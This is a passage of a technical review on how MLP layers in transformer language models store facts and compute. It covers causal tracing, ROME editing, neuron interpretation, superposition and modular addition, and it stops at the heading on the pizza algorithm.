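The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring a single state recovers the answer, that state must carry much of the missing information.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, or almost half. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more in late layers at the end of the prompt.

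A restored state in an early layer might matter because of what later MLP layers compute from it, or because it already contains the answer. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues restored the state but kept that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, though restoring one in a higher layer still had most of its effect. So the middle MLP layers seem to add something that the answer depends on. They proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and output the subject's properties, which attention then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

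### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If that account is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP layer. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let $k$ be the vector of all the neuron activations in the layer and $M$ the matrix whose columns are the output weights $v_i$, so that the layer's output is $Mk$. In ROME, $M$ is the memory and the key is the whole vector $k$, whereas in the 2020 account a key is the input weights of one neuron.

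Suppose we want the Space Needle to be in Paris. ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random openings. Next it searches for an output $y_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". A penalty in the search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the building doesn't become something else in the process. Finally it solves for the new matrix $\hat M$ that gives exactly $\hat M k_* = y_*$ while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The solution is

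$$\hat M = M + \frac{(y_* - M k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = K K^{\top},$$

where the columns of $K$ are activation vectors from ordinary text, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying $\hat M$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $y_*$. For any other activation vector $k$, the output moves by the same vector $y_* - Mk_*$ times

$$\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*} .$$

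A layer with two neurons shows what $C$ does. Let $k_* = (1, 1)$, and suppose that in ordinary text the two neurons' activations are uncorrelated and the first's squared activation is on average 100 times the second's. An input that activates only the first neuron, $k = (1, 0)$, receives about 1% of the change that $k_*$ receives, because the edit acts mainly through the second neuron, which is less active in ordinary text. Without $C$, it would receive 50%.

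Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from their CounterFact dataset. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, both for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. It also shows how often the right answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
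| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing through knowledge neurons barely changed the answers, which is further evidence against the idea that a few neurons store a fact. However, Dai and colleagues had developed the method for BERT. ROME's edits also changed the free text the model generated. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy both before and after the edit.

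ROME's edits, however, work in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle doesn't change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both takes two edits. Human readers also found text generated after ROME edits somewhat less fluent than text generated after a constrained form of fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* warns that the intervention is more finicky than it looks and that people can easily infer too much from it. Its title refers to the best-known example, an edit after which GPT-2 generated text placing the Eiffel Tower across from St Peter's Basilica.

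### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

On average, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects, which seemed to confirm the tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this held for individual facts. If tracing locates the Space Needle's city in layer 5 and Pierre Curie's field in layer 17, then editing each fact should work best in the layer where tracing located it.

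"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, did not predict which layers were best to edit. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each at several layers. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

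ROME left little variation in success to explain. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the figure for layer choice may mostly reflect the last layer. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even when they designed the edit to mimic tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

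Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, and the old association may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that an MLP layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original. Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which correctly identified the subject's last token as the best place to edit. They think it shows where in the computation the information is, and that this need not tell us which weights to change.

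### Recall in stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied where a subject's properties enter the residual stream and how the right one reaches the end of the prompt. They traced the information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model got right. For example, to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", the model has to combine a subject (Beats Music) with a relation (ownership).

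Blocking the last position from attending to the subject across several neighbouring middle or upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in somewhat earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

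The subject's representation becomes much richer before its information moves. Geva and colleagues projected the stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and examined the top 50 tokens, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". The share of these tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing ten attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Removing ten layers of either kind might do general damage, so the comparison between MLP and attention layers is more informative than the 88% alone.

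The model still has to pick one property out of many. At this stage the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. A later attention layer wrote the answer to the last position as its top token in 68% of the prompts, while MLP layers did so in 31%. Among the cases where attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% for GPT-2 XL and 39% for GPT-J. They approximated this link by applying the head's weights to the subject's plain token embeddings, but the result suggests that attention heads store some factual associations themselves.

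In this account, MLP layers still play an important role, but a fact is not stored in one middle layer. Early MLP layers add many properties to the subject's representation, and attention later extracts the one needed to complete the prompt, sometimes adding information from its own weights. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", several independent mechanisms make contributions that add up on the correct answer. If this is typical, the question of where the model stores a fact may have no single answer, even for one prompt.

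### The lookup itself

None of this explains how the early MLP layers turn a name into a set of properties. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) was the most direct attempt to explain it. It studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model made for research, on the narrow task of recalling whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

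"Fact Finding" narrowed down much of the computation that recalls an athlete's sport. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then produce a representation from which a linear projection can extract the sport. These five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes when they were isolated from the rest of the model and given only the combined name tokens. The layers need to do something like a logical AND, because neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify Michael Jordan.

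But the team could not explain how the five layers perform the lookup. It wasn't confined to particular neurons or to a single layer. Breaking the connections between the layers damaged it, so the layers weren't simply doing the same job in parallel. The team found no meaningful intermediate steps. A small artificial network that had memorised arbitrary labels for pairs of integers was no easier to understand, even though the team knew all of its training data.

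Nanda and colleagues suggest that there may be little interpretable structure to find. In pure memorisation, knowing the sports of a thousand athletes doesn't help predict the sport of the next one, so the network has no general rule to follow and its intermediate values have no reason to mean anything. Many real facts can be partly guessed (a name can hint at a nationality), and the network might handle these with more structure. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as an extended embedding table that maps a name of several tokens to a vector of properties, and studying the vector instead of the table. This recommendation is practical and doesn't prove that the table can't be interpreted. They failed to interpret how one model looks up one kind of fact, and they say they can't rule out structure that they missed.

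### How many facts fit into an MLP?

A counting argument helps to explain why the lookup is so spread out. Suppose a layer stores $N$ facts, each with one of $M$ possible answers. There are $M^N$ possible tables, so storing one of them takes $N \log_2 M$ bits. If each of the layer's $P$ weights can hold $b$ bits, then

$$N \le \frac{bP}{\log_2 M} .$$

The maximum number of facts an MLP layer can store grows with its number of weights, not its number of neurons. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million weights. If, for illustration, each weight held one bit and each fact had 1,024 possible answers, the layer could store at most about 470,000 facts, or more than 150 per neuron. A layer with a separate neuron for each fact would use less than 1% of this capacity.

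An MLP can be built to work like a readable table. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes one with three neurons for each pair of a subject and an answer. Given any two of the subject, the relation and the answer, it returns the third, so unlike a ROME edit it works in every direction. But the MLP must be large, with 300,000 neurons for 1,000 subjects and 100 answers.

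*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that much more compact storage is possible. A one-layer transformer can recall every fact in an artificial dataset if the number of its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The same holds for attention weights, and a large enough attention-only model can do the task perfectly, so the task does not require storing facts in MLP layers. A transformer can therefore trade one kind of storage for the other, which fits the evidence from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that some associations are in attention heads.

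These are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. However, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reports that studies of trained models have consistently found that the number of facts they can store grows with model size as fast as the theory allows. That number can still fall short of the theoretical limit by a constant factor.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested whether a transformer can use an MLP whose weights were constructed to store facts. In its task, a sequence of junk tokens contains one key token, and the model must output the matching value at the end. The model could instead memorise the pairs in its attention weights, so the test measures whether its answers follow the facts in the MLP. With the right setup, the answers do follow the MLP, and swapping in a different one can then change all the facts at once.

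The setup is far from an ordinary transformer. It removes the residual connections, makes the transformer and the MLP share their embeddings, freezes the normalisation before the MLP, and fixes the attention layer's value and output matrices so that attention can move a token's vector but can't transform it. These changes enforce the division of labour that the key-value account proposes. In a normal model, the residual connections let information bypass every MLP layer, and the attention weights can also learn facts.

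## What do individual MLP neurons respond to, and why are many hard to explain?

Some MLP neurons are easy to describe. One neuron in OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, activates on the word "weather" and little else. But researchers have found clear descriptions for only a minority of neurons. Many of the others are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

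### How to study a neuron

The usual first step is to read the passages where the neuron is most active, as Geva and colleagues did, but this can mislead badly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that activates on a wide variety of phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". On a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 would have thought the neuron responded to one narrow pattern. The average activation for each token in the vocabulary is a safer guide. By that measure, some neurons that seemed to detect the names of athletes turned out to respond to anything about the athletes' sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to be about Canada.

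A second method projects the neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary, as in the work on MLP layers as memories. This can confirm or refine a guess based on the inputs that activate the neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that are always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones. The lowercase tokens whose logits they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help with web addresses.

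Ablating a neuron tests whether the model's output depends on it. A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it helps to know which ones matter for a given prediction. The *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) ranks neurons by their contribution to the layer's output on a particular prompt, whereas earlier tools often ranked them by activation.

Sparse probing works in the opposite direction, starting with a feature and searching for its neurons. Researchers label a set of texts by whether the feature is present, record the activations $a_i$ of a layer's neurons, and train a classifier that predicts "present" when

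$$c_0 + \sum_{i \in S} c_i a_i > 0, \qquad |S| \le k .$$

The classifier can use at most $k$ neurons, so setting $k = 1$ means finding the single best one. There are too many possible sets $S$ to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups of texts. They then retrained the classifier repeatedly, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. They did this for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

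A neuron can score well as a detector of one feature and still respond to others. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much. Similarly, a feature may not be in superposition even if a probe needs three neurons to detect it. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three easily interpreted neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "soccer".

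### Tokens and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated in over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons are all in the first half of the model. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

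Many of the live neurons in the first half detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens each activated it at least 95% of the time and together accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it miss. Other neurons detect sequences of two or three tokens.

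The "weather" neuron raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", as expected of a neuron that helps predict the next word, but it also lowers the logit of "weather" itself. For over 80% of token detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove the current token from the residual stream once the model no longer needs it. Projecting the output weights of early layers onto the vocabulary is risky, as noted earlier, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why the method so often shows a neuron suppressing its own trigger.

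Other neurons respond to position in the text, regardless of the words. Ten neurons in the second layer of the 125M model are each active in regular bands of positions, and the bands are staggered so that together they cover the whole context. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such neurons and use coarser positional patterns. A 125M model trained without any positional encoding also developed positional neurons, but not the banded kind. Voita and colleagues point out that positional neurons don't fit the key-value account, since their keys don't match text and their values don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words.

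These results depend on details of the architecture. The 350M OPT model, which applies layer normalisation after each block instead of before it, had no dead neurons.

### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of Pythia that respond to particular kinds of text, including French, US patent documents and code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1B model activates on it only when the surrounding code is in Go.

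Ablating a context neuron worsens the model's predictions in that context but barely affects its predictions on other text. Zeroing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70M model and by 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, so it can probably spread the same function over more neurons.

These are among the best candidates for monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature. Proving that a neuron is monosemantic is very hard. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, and one would have to search billions of tokens to rule out a rare second meaning. Some features get their own neuron only in larger models, while others split into more specific features. For example, a small model may have one neuron for text in capitals where a large one has separate neurons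 for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If the same neuron appears in models trained from different random starting weights, it is less likely to be an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such models. For each neuron $i$ in the first model, they found the most similar neuron in each of the other four, using the correlation $\rho$ between activations over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline:

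$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\Big(\max_j \rho(i, j_m) - \max_j \rho(i, \tilde{\jmath}_m)\Big),$$

where $\tilde{\jmath}_m$ runs over random mixtures of the neurons in a layer of model $m$. The baseline shows how well a neuron would match if individual neurons were no more special than any other direction. Taking an excess above 0.5 as the threshold, which is an arbitrary choice, they classed 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium as universal, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

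The figures are lower than one might expect, given that the models had the same architecture and training data. The models could still have learned the same features and divided them among neurons differently, as one would expect if most features don't have a neuron to themselves.

The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a neuron that activates most on that letter alone and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to whether the previous token contains a comma, to negation, or to places in Japan. From about the middle of the model onwards, more and more neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the logits of such a set become much more common. This qualifies Geva and colleagues' earlier conclusion that MLP layers mostly work by promoting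 tokens. Yet a neuron that suppresses years is far more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several imperfect neurons, some raising logits and some lowering them, combine into a better estimate.

A few neurons control attention heads. A head has to attend to some token, and when its function isn't needed, it often attends to the first token, from which it copies very little. Some neurons write to the residual stream in a direction that increases a later head's attention to the first token, which in effect turns the head off.

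*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five more GPT-2 models, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

In the last layer of GPT-2 small, a handful of neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This is puzzling because training penalises large weights, and a neuron in the last layer has nothing to influence except the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these "entropy neurons" act. Before unembedding the final stream $x$, the model normalises it:

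$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}.$$

The mechanism has three steps:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the stream in a direction that $W_U$ almost ignores. The numerator's contribution to the logits therefore stays nearly the same.
2. The added vector increases the variance of $x$, so $s$ grows.
3. Dividing by a larger $s$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which makes the probabilities more even without changing their order.

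In the earlier example of a two-token vocabulary, logits of 2 and 0 gave the first token a probability of 88%. If the neuron doubles $s$, the logits become 1 and 0 and the probability falls to 73%. The first token is still more likely than the second, but the prediction is less confident.

This only works if the unembedding matrix $W_U$ has directions that have almost no effect on the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions, even though it has far more tokens than residual stream dimensions and $W_U$ could therefore use every dimension. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

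To confirm that normalisation is responsible, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation, first letting $s$ change in response and then holding it at its original value. Holding $s$ fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and for some of them nearly all of it. The usual practice of treating the normalisation factor as a constant would therefore hide much of this effect. The team found entropy neurons in seven models, up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

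Entropy neurons seem to hedge against confident mistakes. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. When the input was 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy, the neuron became more active on the copy, where induction heads make the model very confident. Capping its activation at the average from the first 100 tokens lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron most of the way back to its normal activation.

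Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency" neurons, which shift the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training data. Predicting these frequencies is the best a model can do when it has no information about the next token. One such neuron in Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the overall frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them too often.

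### Automated descriptions

Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model that isn't given the real activations then uses the description to simulate the neuron, predicting its activation on every token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

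Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on "storm" and "tax" and 0 on two other tokens, and its description is "words about weather". The simulation might predict 10 for "storm" and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is then 0.58, because the description covers only one of the two words the neuron responds to.

The team's announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), says that the "vast majority" of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those written by humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its descriptions in light of possible counterexamples, and when the neurons came from models with different activation functions. Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024) reports that scores "plummet" for larger models. A low score can mean that the description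 is bad, that the simulation is bad, or that the neuron has no short description, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

High scores are also weak evidence that a description is accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the same descriptions literally and tested whether each neuron activates on all and only the text that fits its description, and whether the model uses the neuron to process the concept described. Even the descriptions that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

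The descriptions have since become better and cheaper to produce. Choi, Huang and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report that its descriptions match a human expert's on automated metrics. This is good evidence that machines can describe neurons as well as people can, but the neurons may still be hard to describe, since an expert will also do badly on a neuron that responds to 50 unrelated things.

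Much of the later work describes learned features instead of neurons. A single family of models can have tens of millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), so scoring has to take little compute. One method, "fuzzing", replaces the simulation with a yes-or-no question. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, a model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and judges whether they fit the description. The passages come from the whole range of activations, not just the top, which guards against mistakes like the one with the German words.

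### Why neurons are polysemantic

The best evidence about polysemantic neurons in language models comes from phrases that mean something different from their separate words. "Social security" is two tokens, and a model must detect when they occur together. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia for neurons that detect any of 21 such phrases. Many neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from its separate words, but on a wider range of text, every one of these neurons also activated on a huge number of unrelated phrases.

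The model can still recover the right phrase by combining neurons. For example, if three neurons each respond to 100 phrases and only "social security" is on all three lists, any other phrase activates at most two of them, so a high total identifies "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer that behave roughly like this. Each is ambiguous alone, but their summed activation separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. This works particularly well for phrases because only one two-token phrase can end at any position, so the neurons never need to represent two at once.

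The geometry is easier to see in a smaller case. Suppose a model has to store three features in two dimensions. It can give them the directions

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87),$$

which are 120 degrees apart. The stored vector $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read feature $i$ back, we take the dot product $w_i \cdot h$ and apply a ReLU.

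| Features present | $h$ | Dot products | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first row are interference, the effect of one feature on the value read for another. The ReLU removes them, so the model recovers any single feature exactly. When two features are active at once, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are active, the output is the same as when none are.

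Whether sharing reduces error depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, sharing gives an expected squared error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing that the third is absent gives an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing has about 66 times less error. At $p = 0.5$, it is slightly worse.

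Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem in 2022. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review these toy models. A network compresses a list of feature strengths $f$ into a shorter vector $Wf$, and training minimises the error of the reconstruction:

$$\big\| f - \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W f + b) \big\|^2 .$$

When features were rarely present, the networks learned to store more features than they had dimensions, sometimes in the triangle above. Interference is much weaker in a larger space. The typical overlap between $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions can be as low as $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$, which is 0.5 for the triangle but only 0.035 for 10,000 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

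Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, since there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two neurons store two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each feature activates both neurons, but the features don't interfere with each other. The "social security" neurons, however, are hard to explain without superposition.

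### Computing with features in superposition

The toy model only stores features and reads them back. Its compressed vector has no nonlinearity, so it is more like the residual stream than an MLP layer. An MLP layer has to compute *new* features from the ones it receives, which takes more dimensions than storing the same number of features.

Hänni and colleagues, whose AND neuron appeared in the first section, show how neurons can share this work. They connect each ReLU neuron to a random selection of the input features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two of its features are present. To read "A and B", they average the neurons connected to both. If only A and B are present, each of these neurons outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are present, only the neurons also connected to C activate. When each neuron is connected to 10% of the features,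 the average is then about 0.1, which is easy to tell apart from 1.

Adler and Shavit (2024) used a counting argument, like the one for stored facts, to find a lower bound on layer width. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any chosen list of $d'$ ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. There are $d'!$ possible orders, so the weights must hold roughly $d' \log d'$ bits. A layer of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, $m$ must be at least about $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$. The table compares the main results, as Shi and colleagues report them, for inputs with only a few features present at a time. Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

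| Task | Width |
| --- | --- |
| Store $d'$ features | $O(\log d')$ |
| Compute all ANDs of $d$ features, one input per feature | $O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log^8 d)$ |
| Compute all ANDs of $d$ features, inputs in superposition | $\tilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-2}\sqrt{d})$ |
| Compute any chosen list of $d'$ ANDs, at least | $\Omega(\sqrt{d' \log d'})$ |
| Compute any chosen list of $d'$ ANDs, at most | $O(\sqrt{d'}\log d')$ |

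Ignoring constant factors, a million features fit into about 20 dimensions, but computing a million arbitrary ANDs takes a width of about 4,500. The second and third rows from Hänni and colleagues are consistent with the lower bound because they concern one fixed set of ANDs, not every possible list. They also concern very large networks. For a million features, $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion, so the second row is of little use for models of a realistic size.

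Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights makes every pairwise AND readable with a linear probe. So finding an AND in a language model with a probe doesn't show that the model learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

As with the proofs about storing facts, training might not find these weights. The 2022 toy models offered some evidence that it can. One network had fewer hidden neurons than features, and it learned to output the absolute value of each feature by sharing neurons among them. Braun and colleagues (2025) then trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

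Bhagat and colleagues (2026) disputed this by showing that the network's residual connection and fixed random embedding change the task. The network was learning to output $\text{ReLU}(f) + Mf$, where $M$ mixes the features linearly. When they set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared, so the network's low loss seems to have come from fitting the mixture rather than from computing extra ReLUs. However, Bhagat and colleagues don't fully explain how the network uses $M$, and their curves come from single training runs.

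Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and tried different loss functions. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it computed all 100 features approximately, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but in this toy model that depends on the loss function. Language models train on a different loss and a very different task, so we can't infer from either result how much computation in superposition happens in their MLP layers.

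## What algorithms have been found inside MLP layers?

The most complete explanations of MLP layers come from small networks trained to add numbers. In language models, researchers have found the MLP layers and neurons behind a few numerical tasks, but they know less about how those neurons work.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. A clock adds modulo 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but still failed on most others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%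 only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
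$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

For each possible answer $c$, it then computes

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The output weights can do this last step alone, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer. But adding the angles means multiplying values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, which no linear map can do.

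On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 5, we add the angles 300° and 150°. The cosine of the sum is $0.5 \times (-0.87) - (-0.87) \times 0.5 = 0$ and the sine is $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$. These are the coordinates of the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers, one frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At frequency $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widened the gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

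Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. The weights from the neurons to the logits read almost exclusively from ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

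These results describe the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how its ReLU neurons compute one from the other. A ReLU can't multiply two numbers directly. Two of the attention heads do some of the multiplication, since their attention patterns also depend on the input. The formulas for the neurons were fitted to their activations and don't explain how those activations arise.

### The pizza algorithm

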